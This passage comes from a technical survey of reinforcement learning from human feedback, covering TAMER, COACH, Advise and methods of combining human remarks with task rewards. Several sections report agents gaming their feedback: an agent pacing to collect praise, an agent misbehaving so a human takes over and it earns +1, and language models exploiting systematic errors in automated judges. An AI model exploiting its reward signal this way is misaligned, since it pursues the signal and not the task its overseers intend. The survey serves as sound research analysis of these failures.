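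A later experiment suggests that people's remarks can sometimes work as rewards. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the grid task but made the goal lead straight back to the start, so that praise could continue after a success. High discount factors no longer did harm, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, although the differences among the settings below 1 were not significant. Likewise, if the goal in the corridor sends the agent back to cell 1, an agent that keeps walking right earns 10 at every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. Turning back in cell 3 and pacing is still worth only 47.4.

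Knox and Stone also placed an obstacle on the best route for the agents that had reached the goal five times. Of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found a way round, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower settings. An agent that considers only the next remark learns what to do in each cell but not what the goal is, so its trainer has to teach the detour step by step.

This success depended on the task being small. The learner knew how the grid worked and recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mainly updated cells near the agent, as a learner in a large task would have to, the median time to the first success rose from 70 steps to 250. Nearby cells received more updates, mostly positive, so the agent valued them more highly than cells it hadn't reached yet. A discount factor of 0 is therefore safer when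 tasks end at a goal or are too big to plan through. This is partly because of how learning algorithms work, and it doesn't prove that people mean their remarks as long-run values.

### Eight ways to combine H with a task reward

TAMER discards the task reward even when there is one. The task reward is correct but gives little information at each step, so Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to use it together with a trainer's remarks, which are rich but fallible. They took H from a finished training session and gave it to a SARSA(λ) learner in Mountain Car. The table lists their eight methods, with Najar and Chetouani's names for the first, fourth, sixth and seventh. The last column compares total reward over 500 episodes when the Q-values start low.

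| | Method | How H enters | Weight shrinks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward shaping | R + βH replaces R | Yes | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| 2 | Extra input | H becomes a feature for computing Q | No | Worse |
| 3 | Starting values | Q starts as a multiple of H | No | Small, unreliable gain |
| 4 | Q-augmentation | Q + βH replaces Q everywhere | No | Better |
| 5 | Extra action | "Do what H prefers" becomes an option | No | Better with the best trainer's H, worse with a typical one |
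| 6 | Action biasing | Q + βH, only when choosing | Yes | Best |
| 7 | Control sharing | H makes the choice with some probability | Yes | Second best |
| 8 | Potentials | The highest H in a state serves as its potential | No | Little effect |

The four methods with names differ in how far H gets into the learner.

**Reward shaping** works as before, but with predicted remarks in place of raw ones and a weight that shrinks:

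R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β H(s, a)

The Q-values stay distorted until β has shrunk and the agent has revisited the states concerned.

**Q-augmentation** leaves the reward alone and changes the values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β H(s, a)

The agent uses this sum both to choose actions and to calculate its updates. In the 2010 experiments β was constant, while Najar and Chetouani give the same formula with a shrinking β. With a constant β and a table of values, the method is less intrusive than it looks. The error at each step is

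r + γ [Q(s′, a′) + βH(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)]

An ordinary learner would compute the same error if the initial values in its table were βH higher, so H works as a first guess, just as a potential does.

**Action biasing** uses the sum only at the moment of choice:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + β H(s, a)]

Here argmax means the action with the largest bracketed value. The updates use only Q and the task reward. PIES, which adds accumulated advice to the Q-values and fades it out, has the same form.

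In **control sharing**, with probability min(β, 1) the agent takes the action with the highest value of H, and otherwise it chooses by its Q-values.

Action biasing and control sharing thus keep H out of the updates, although H still affects which experiences the agent has. With SARSA, H also indirectly affects the learned values, because SARSA learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including H's influence on that behaviour.

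### Which one won

Knox and Stone used two feedback models, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of the 19 trainers, and ran each condition at least 30 times. Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models and roughly tied for the best final performance. Plain TAMER was already strong with the best trainer's model, and only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward.

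The paper gives the margins only in bar charts. The scale for final performance runs from 90 to 115 steps per episode, so the gains are modest in absolute terms, but they seem to last. When Knox and Stone ran SARSA(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, it still took 98.8 or 102.8 steps per episode at the end, depending on its starting values. Nearly all the methods that beat it at 500 episodes were already doing better than that at that point.

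The starting Q-values affected the results surprisingly strongly. Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so the true Q-values are far below 0. If they all start at 0, any action looks worse once the agent has tried it. H steers the agent towards good actions, so their values drop first, and the untried bad actions then look better. Starting at about −120 reverses this, because a good action's value rises when the agent tries it. SARSA(λ) alone did better starting at 0, but almost every combination with H did better starting at −120.

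Knox and Stone attribute the success of the best methods to influencing the agent gently and reducing that influence smoothly. Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing were the only methods whose weight shrank, by 2% after each episode, and all three did well. Action biasing and Q-augmentation are therefore hard to compare, because they differ both in where H enters and in whether β shrinks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also covers a single task, and for each method Knox and Stone report the best of several weights. In later experiments, which added a pole-balancing task, they again found that the two methods that act on the choice of action gave the most consistent gains. Methods that mixed the two signals in one value function were sensitive to the weight.

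The weak result for potentials is evidence against the view that H estimates long-run value. If it did, the highest H in a state would show how promising the state is and would make a good potential. In the corridor, someone who says "good" to every step right gives each cell the same highest H, say 1, while the true values are 6.2, 8 and 10. The remarks rank the actions within a cell correctly but don't show which cell is better. Knox and Stone draw the same conclusion for their trainers, but note that people may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about how good each state is. So the evidence supports a weaker version of the view, in which a remark indicates how actions rank in one state but is not a Q-value.

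### One mistaken "wrong"

Once H and Q are added together, the size of the number given to a remark matters again. Suppose the agent has already learned the correct Q-values in cell 1, 6.2 for right and 4.58 for left, and H is −1 for right because the person said "wrong" by mistake. All other entries of H are 0. The two Q-values differ by 1.62, so under action biasing the mistake reverses the choice when βH is below −1.62. With β = 2, the agent compares 4.2 for right with 4.58 for left, so it goes left and walks into the wall.

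If β shrinks by 2% after every run, it falls to 1.60 after 11 runs, and the agent goes right again. Starting from β = 10, this takes 91 runs. The agent then recovers fully, because the mistake never entered the Q-learner's table. But β shrinks only at the end of a run, and a Q-learner that always takes the top-rated action would stay at the wall forever. It needs an occasional random move or a limit on the number of steps to end the run. Shrinking β also removes correct advice at the same rate as mistakes.

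The other three methods handle the same mistake differently:

- With Q-augmentation and a constant β of 2, the agent also starts by choosing left. A single move right, perhaps a random one, raises the sum for right from 4.2 to 5.2 if the learning rate is 0.5, and that is enough to correct the choice. The stored Q-value eventually settles at 8.2, which cancels the −2. If β shrinks after that, right looks too good for a while.
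- With control sharing, the size of the mistake is irrelevant, since H ranks left first either way. A β of 2 gives H full control for 35 runs. When the probability has fallen to 0.5, the agent hits the wall once per run on average before it leaves cell 1.
- With reward shaping, the mistake doesn't change the choice at all. The step right now yields −3, so its Q-value falls to 4.2. But the agent can reach the goal only by taking that step eventually, and waiting just delays the fine, so the value of left falls too, to 2.78.

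Reward shaping would tolerate mistaken blame of up to 16.2 in this cell, ten times as much as action biasing. But if the person mistakenly says "good" about left, both methods fail once the remark is worth more than 1.62. Reward shaping loses its advantage here because the agent can collect the bonus at the wall repeatedly. Which method is safer therefore depends on whether the trainer's errors are mostly blame or mostly praise.

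### Writing human signals into the Q-values

A more recent method writes the person's judgement directly into the Q-values and then lets those values spread. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, by Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), a person supervises an agent, such as a simulated car, and takes over the controls whenever it does something wrong. Taking over conveys more than a remark because it also demonstrates what to do, but the rejection of the agent's action still works much like saying "wrong".

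For every moment of takeover, the method pulls the Q-value of the person's action a_h towards +1 and that of the agent's own action a_n towards −1, by minimising

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

There is no task reward. For all steps, with or without a takeover, the method also minimises the usual difference between neighbouring values, with the reward left out:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

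Suppose the agent goes right in cell 1 on its own, then tries to go left in cell 2, and the person takes over and goes right. In cell 2, the labels pull the value of right towards +1 and the value of left towards −1. If the value of right in cell 2 reaches 1, the second formula pulls the value of right in cell 1 towards 0.9, although the person did nothing there. TAMER, with its discount factor of 0, could spread a judgement only to situations that look similar, while proxy value propagation also spreads it back to the steps that led there.

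It does so without recreating the reward loop. The +1 is a target for one entry, so the agent doesn't earn another +1 by passing through cell 2 again, and every extra step multiplies the value by 0.9.

Peng and colleagues also tried using +1 and −1 as rewards instead, but the agent learned nothing useful however much the person helped. During a takeover, only the person's action is carried out, so the state the agent's action would have led to is unknown. The learner can't calculate an update for the −1 without that state, which left only the +1 to learn from. The agent learned to behave badly enough that the person took over, because that earned it the +1.

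The researchers tested the method on a grid task, in two driving simulators and in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. For the same number of steps, it did much better than the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on. That comparison can't show how much the −1 labels contributed, because each came with a demonstration of the right action. If a person could only say "wrong", the agent would get the −1 label but would have to find the right action itself.

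## Feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour

On the third of the five views, a remark compares the action with what this learner usually does. A swimming teacher, for example, says "good" to a clumsy stroke in the first lesson and "no, keep your legs straight" to the same stroke a month later. If people judge this way, their remarks don't fit TAMER's assumption that every action in every state has one correct rating, which the agent can work out from enough remarks.

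MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues argue for this view in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They point out that animal trainers deliberately learn to teach this way. Trainers praise an action less as the animal adopts it, and they praise bigger improvements more. They also reward a flawed action if it is better than the animal's current behaviour, then punish the same action once the animal can do better.

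A fixed reward function or table of values can't represent feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour, because it assigns only one number to each action in each state. If a trainer gives a move +1 when a beginner makes it and −1 when an advanced learner does, a model that averages the two will predict 0, which is wrong in both cases.

### The same step from a bad dog and a good dog

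To test whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. Before starting, participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs avoided them but took a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

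After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Labels marked punishments such as scolding on one side and praise and treats on the other, with "Do Nothing" at 0. Each dog made three walks, which the experimenters had programmed in advance, so the feedback had no effect. The first two walks matched the dog's description, and the third was always the "alright" one. The comparison uses the response to the first step of that third walk:

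| First two walks | Third walk | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group, the improving condition, differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), and those two did not differ significantly from each other. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. The evidence that people actively praised the improvement is fairly weak, since the result was significant only in a one-sided test (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05).

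The experiment supports the general claim better than it supports any exact formula. The unchanged dog received the lowest mean score, but if people had scored only the change from the dog's usual behaviour, it should have received about 0 and the declining dog should have received the lowest score. People may have been punishing the unchanged dog for ignoring two walks' worth of criticism.

Other data also suggest that people's standards change over time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined scores from 50 people who each guided agents in three games for 5 or 10 minutes per game. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal, though lapses of attention could also explain the variation. They therefore compare scores only within 5-second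 windows, so that a slow drift in the person's standard has little effect. Agents trained without these windows performed worse.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher too. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining clear-cut votes stayed flat. Voters' standards seem to follow progress across all models, whereas the dog experiment concerns one learner's own past.

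### The advantage shrinks as the learner improves

The advantage is a number that behaves much like these remarks. For a policy π, first take the value of a state, which is the average of its Q-values weighted by how often the agent picks each action:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Subtracting this average from a Q-value gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an agent in the corridor already goes right in cells 2 and 3, and in cell 1 it goes right with probability p. With only two moves available, the definition simplifies to

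A(right) = (1 − p) [Q(right) − Q(left)]

At p = 0.1, the advantage of going right is 7.67. It falls to 1.47 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. The move's Q-value stays at 6.2 throughout, but the agent has less to gain from choosing it as p rises. Consistent with this, trainers tend to comment less as training goes on. That alone is weak evidence, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, because trainers also get tired. But fatigue wouldn't explain why the same step got a positive response in one group and a negative one in another.

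The advantage of a move can also change sign depending on the agent's current behaviour. A third move in cell 1, a slow step right that costs 2 instead of 1, would have a Q-value of −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2. For an agent that always walks into the wall in cell 1, the state is worth −10, so the slow step has an advantage of +15.2. For an agent that always takes the normal step, the state is worth 6.2, so the slow step has an advantage of −1. Similarly, the "alright" dog's route was an improvement for one dog and a decline for another.

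The optimal advantage compares an action with the best policy instead of the learner's current one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses it to model how people choose between two stretches of behaviour. The optimal advantage stays fixed during learning and is never above 0, so it can't account for praise for a second-best action.

### COACH: putting the person in the critic's place

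MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into a form of policy shaping called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and the aim is to change them so that the expected return J goes up. The direction of steepest increase is the gradient, written ∇. A theorem that Sutton and colleagues published in 1999 gives it as

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

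where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted.

Three steps lead from this formula to COACH:

1. By the chain rule, ∇π = π ∇log π. The inner sum is therefore the average of ∇log π(a|s) Q(s, a) over the actions the agent takes, and the agent can estimate it from one action at a time.
2. Subtracting V(s) from every Q-value in a state leaves the average unchanged. The probabilities always sum to 1, so Σₐ ∇π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0. This replaces Q with the advantage.
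3. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm trains a second component, the critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH uses the person's remark f instead.

The resulting update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

In the corridor, each move in cell 1 has a preference θ, and the probability of a move is proportional to e^θ. Both preferences start at 0, so each move has probability 0.5. The agent goes right and the person says "good", so f is +1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the right preference and −0.5 for the left. With α = 0.5, the preferences become 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of going right rises to 0.62.

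An agent that already goes right 90% of the time learns less from the same "good". The gradient is only 0.1, so the probability of going right rises to 0.909. If that agent makes one of its rare moves left and hears "wrong", the probability of going right rises to 0.957. If the person says nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, if the remarks equal the advantage on average. The second step of the derivation also holds if the remarks are too generous or too harsh by any amount in a given state, as long as the amount is the same for every action there. This makes individual updates noisier but doesn't bias them. Giving such feedback is hard because the person must judge how the agent usually behaves, which they can only estimate by watching.

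### Simulated trainers and a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a grid of 8 × 5 cells, using a program as the trainer. The goal was worth +5, and the cells on the direct route to it cost 1 each. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times:

| What the remarks contained | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor at first setting, reasonable once remarks also affected earlier steps |
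| Mainly +1 for each correct action | Failed, because it avoided ending the run | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| The advantage | Struggled, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the result can't show which kind people give. Only COACH worked with all three kinds of feedback, after the adjustment in the first row. The test also used a simplified version of TAMER which, according to its stated formula, added up the remarks for each action instead of correcting a prediction.

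The group then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed at the two that the trainer taught in parts.

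The researchers traced part of this failure to what happens when praise tapers off. Suppose a burst of button presses has raised TAMER's prediction for staying still to 8, and its prediction for moving forward is 5. The robot stays still, and the trainer presses the praise button once, for +1. Because 1 is less than 8, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still. If it corrects half the error, the prediction drops to 4.5, which is below 5, so the robot drives off just after being praised for staying. The researchers produced this effect consistently on the real robot. Under COACH, any positive remark makes the praised action more likely. The test demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it used a single expert trainer, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise with ordinary users.

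*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learned from images in the video game Minecraft. The system, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 remarks. The two trainers, again members of the research team, made mostly negative remarks at the start and fewer remarks as the agent improved.

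When Arumugam and colleagues ran the original COACH for comparison, it sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback. They suspect that its direct mapping from images to actions caused this. The update rule also makes such a state hard to leave. If the corridor agent goes left with probability 0.99 and is told "wrong", the gradient is 0.01, so the probability barely changes. Deep COACH counters this by adding a term that pushes the probabilities towards equality. Because the agent always takes the most likely action, a few remarks are then enough to change what it does.

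### Episodic COACH and the missing discount factor

People don't always comment on improvement, so an algorithm built for one kind of feedback may receive another. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues consider trainers who give the task's immediate reward (reward feedback), 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other (policy feedback), or the advantage (advantage feedback). They argue that COACH can behave sub-optimally because it ignores the discount factor.

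The problem involves COACH's eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients that lets a remark affect earlier steps:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α f e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old steps fade from the trace. At λ = 1 they don't fade, so COACH credits each action with the plain sum of all remarks from that point on.

Shah and colleagues give an example with five states. From the middle state, going right gives a reward of 10 immediately, while going left gives 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so going right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. COACH with λ = 1 compares 14 with 10 and goes left whatever the value of γ, even at γ = 0.5, when the correct comparison is 9 with 10.

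Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, fixes λ at 1 and multiplies each remark by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began:

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

Collecting the terms that belong to the action at step t shows what the factor does. That action's contribution to the total change is

α γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (fₜ + γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …)

where fₜ is the remark on the action at step t. The bracket is now a properly discounted return. The γᵗ in front gives less weight to states the agent reaches late, as d(s) in Sutton's theorem requires.

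Setting λ equal to γ in the original COACH would also produce the right bracket and repair the five-state example. Only the factor γᵗ in front would still be missing. In a small table like the corridor's, where each cell has its own preferences, omitting this factor mainly changes how fast each cell learns. Omitting it can do serious harm when states share parameters. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) constructs a case in which the agent must follow the same policy in every state, and updates without the factor drive it to the worst policy available.

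Even so, most modern policy-gradient methods omit the factor, for stability and to reduce noise, according to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023). With the factor included, a trainer would quickly notice the drawback, because on a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, with a discount factor of 0.99, a remark made ten seconds into a run would have about 5% of its original weight.

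### What the proofs cover

Shah and colleagues show that, with reward feedback, E-COACH's expected update matches that of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. E-COACH therefore converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but some changes would still help), so it may not find the best policy. They also note that people rarely give reward feedback.

The concern with advantage feedback is that the trace adds up later remarks that already account for the future. But the probability-weighted advantages in any state sum to 0, so those later remarks cancel on average and leave only the advantage of the action itself. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original COACH can fail with advantage feedback. Its abstract lists this among the three failure cases, but a later section accepts the original argument that COACH should converge.

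The proof for policy feedback gives the intended policy a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which assumes that approval never stops. In the corridor, however, approval stops at the goal. An agent that walks there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while one that paces between cells 1 and 2 collects 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26. An algorithm that maximises the sum of this feedback will therefore learn to pace, as it did when praise counted as a reward.

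Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a 10 × 10 grid, averaging 10 runs of each. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER failed with reward feedback, as expected, and had difficulty with advantage feedback. Q-learning has a convergence proof for reward feedback but none for advantage feedback, where every change in the policy also changes the remarks. Q-learning succeeded with policy feedback here, although it had learned to avoid the goal under similar remarks in the earlier grid. The experiment left out the original COACH, so it doesn't show whether the added discount factor improves learning in practice.

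## Feedback as evidence about which action is right

A learner that treats "good" as a reward, a value or an advantage has to give it a size, because all three are quantities. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues avoid this by treating "right" or "wrong" as a statement about the action the agent just took. They assume that the person knows the right action in each state, but that some statements are false because people make mistakes and signals get garbled. The agent therefore has to estimate how likely it is that the action was right.

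Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, argue that treating feedback as evidence is also easier for the teacher, who only has to judge one move at a time. If remarks serve as rewards, the teacher has to keep track of the whole run, because the penalty for a move that creates a problem must exceed the total reward the agent can get from the good moves that limit the damage. In a task like dancing, where the steps themselves are the goal, they think it is correct almost by definition to treat feedback as labels on actions.

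### From remarks to a probability

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, models the teacher with one parameter, C, the probability that a remark is correct. At C = 1 the teacher is always right, and at C = 0.5 the remarks are no better than chance.

Suppose an action has received u "right" remarks and v "wrong" ones. If the action is good, every "right" was correct and every "wrong" was a mistake, so the probability of hearing this sequence of remarks is C^u (1 − C)^v. If the action is bad, the roles swap and the probability is C^v (1 − C)^u. Advise assumes that before any remarks, the action is as likely to be good as bad. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives

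P(good) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves only the difference D = u − v:

P(good) = C^D / [C^D + (1 − C)^D]

With C = 0.7 and D = 3, this is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93. Seven "right" and four "wrong" remarks give the same answer as three "right" remarks and no "wrong" ones.

Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by C / (1 − C), where C is the probability that the teacher's feedback is correct. This factor is 2.3 for C = 0.7 and 9 for C = 0.9. At C = 0.2, a "right" divides the odds by 4, so an agent that knows its teacher is usually wrong can learn as much from them as from a teacher who is correct 80% of the time.

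### Adding the agent's own experience

The agent also learns from the task reward. Advise combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This rule is correct if the sources are independent.

Suppose the agent's own policy in cell 1 of the corridor gives right a probability of 0.4 and left 0.6. Right has a D of 3 and left has received no remarks, so their probabilities of being good are 0.93 and 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.37 for right and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left, so the agent goes right with probability 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.30) = 0.55.

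That is a small effect for three approving remarks, and more praise would add little. Even if the agent were certain that going right is good, it would go right with probability only 0.57, because the formula allows any number of actions to be good and praise for going right is therefore no evidence against going left. Three "wrong" remarks about going left, with none about going right, would have a larger effect, raising the probability of going right to 0.82.

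Cederborg and colleagues used this version, with C = 0.7. In the 2013 experiments, Griffith and colleagues instead assumed that the person has a single right action in mind for each state. A "right" for one action then counts against all the others, and the weight of an action a becomes

C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions)

In the example, the weights are 0.343 for right and 0.027 for left, and the probability of going right rises to 0.89. So the number of actions the teacher might consider good matters more here than a few extra remarks.

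In the NeurIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping*, which the conference published with the paper, one reviewer objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. Griffith and colleagues replied that the count never enters the agent's value estimates. That is true, but the objection has some force. Many agents choose actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. For such an agent, the single-action version of Advise is equivalent to adding

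τ D ln[C / (1 − C)]

to the Q-value at the moment of choice. This is a form of action biasing with a weight that doesn't fade. What Advise contributes is a way to calculate the weight: with τ = 1.5 and C = 0.7, each remark is worth 1.27.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. Frogger had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent received 500 points for winning, 10 for each pellet, −500 for losing and −1 for each step.

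The underlying learner was Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a bell curve of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent draws many samples from these curves and counts how often each action has the highest value to estimate the probability that it is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by its own.

The teacher was a program that used a person's labels of the best action in every state. This let the experimenters choose how often it commented and how often it was correct. Where several actions were equally good, they penalized the agent 10 points for taking any but one of them, to satisfy the assumption that only one action is right.

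They compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping. For the methods that depend on the size of a remark, they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept whichever worked best with a perfect teacher. The scores below show total reward over 300 episodes as a share of the maximum possible, measured from Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher, which counts as 0:

| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
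|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comments, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Comments 10% of the time, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Comments 50% of the time, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Always comments, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
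| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

(The published table swaps the settings of the 10% and 55% teachers. The ones here follow the paper's text and figures.)

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases. It led clearly in both games with the perfect teacher, and the nearly random teacher barely hurt its performance. Reward shaping led to the same problem as in the corridor, where the agent kept pacing. In Frogger, when feedback was sparse or wrong, any remark worth more than 1 could trap the agent in an endless loop. In Pac-Man, the agent went back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost approached.

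The comparison favors Advise because it received the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept the settings that suited a perfect teacher. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have done better, and they tested this for action biasing. In Pac-Man, making each remark worth 1,000 helped when the teacher was 80% correct. When the teacher was 55% correct, it made the agent perform far worse than it did alone, and the best value was 0. The best value therefore depends on the teacher's reliability, which Advise takes as an input. In a shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues (2013) claim only "similar performance" to the earlier methods, with more robustness to noisy feedback.

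They also enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars and 33,360 states, without changing any settings. Advise still sped up learning. The other three methods made almost no difference, because their weights faded too quickly for a game that takes much longer to learn.

### Mistakes that repeat

The formula treats every remark as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. If the second and third "right" only repeat the first, the probability that the action is good is 0.7, not 0.93. Enough remarks will always lead the agent to the right action if errors are independent and C is above 0.5, but if the teacher has a fixed misconception, more remarks only make the agent more confident in the mistake.

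Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. The same issue arises in training language models, where automated checkers mark answers right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in these marks. One study found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent evidence. If nine people with C = 0.7 all said "right", the formula would give a probability of 0.9995 that the action is right, but two independent votes justify only 0.84.

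Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training down. In one experiment, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with the marks reversed for 40% of the training questions, and to 75.85% with all the marks correct. But another model collapsed with 30% reversed. Systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit may stall or ruin training even if they are rare at first. These models use the marks as rewards, so the results don't test Advise directly, but they show how much can depend on assuming that errors are random.

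Using a single C also assumes that praise and blame are equally reliable. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Rate or Fate?*, an analysis of language-model training that they checked on a model that writes Python code. They find that learning works if good answers are marked right more often than bad ones. When good answers are marked wrong as often as bad ones are marked right, this condition reduces to C > 0.5.

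A lenient teacher who says "right" to 95% of good moves and 60% of bad ones easily meets that condition. But bad moves still get more "right" than "wrong" remarks, so the version of Advise that allows several good actions eventually rates every move as good. The single-action version does better because it compares the counts between moves. D grows on average by 0.9 per remark for a good move and by 0.2 for a bad one, so the good move ends up with the higher D if both get a similar number of remarks.

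### Estimating the teacher's reliability

The true value of C is unknown outside a simulation. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong guesses for it with a teacher who was correct 80% of the time. Guessing 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Guessing 1.0 made learning faster than using the true value of 0.8, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a bad policy when feedback is very infrequent.

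*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) found that assuming C = 0.8 for every teacher severely hurt performance when that value was wrong. The paper's method instead estimates C during training by checking the remarks against what the agent has learned for itself.

Suppose the agent's experience makes it 90% sure that moving right is best in cell 1, and the teacher has called that move "right" once and "wrong" four times. If moving right is best, one of the five remarks was correct; if it isn't, four were. The expected number of correct remarks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the first estimate of C is 1.3 / 5 = 0.26. Because this estimate is below 0.5, the "wrong" remarks count as further evidence for moving right. Repeating the calculation with this evidence lowers the estimate to 0.20. The method then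 averages its estimates over the states the agent visits.

Yamagata and colleagues tried this in Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, each commenting 20% of the time. All eight estimates of C converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than one without teachers and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. In separate runs, a single teacher with C = 0.2 was about as helpful as one with C = 0.8.

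The weakness of this method is that the agent must learn something about which move is right before it can judge its teacher. If it gives both moves in cell 1 a probability of 0.5, the estimate of C from that cell is 0.5 whatever the teacher has said, and with a C of 0.5 the agent ignores the remarks. The teacher's remarks therefore help least at the start, when the agent needs help most. Using a single average for each teacher also hides the situations in which a mostly reliable teacher is unreliable.

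### States that never recur

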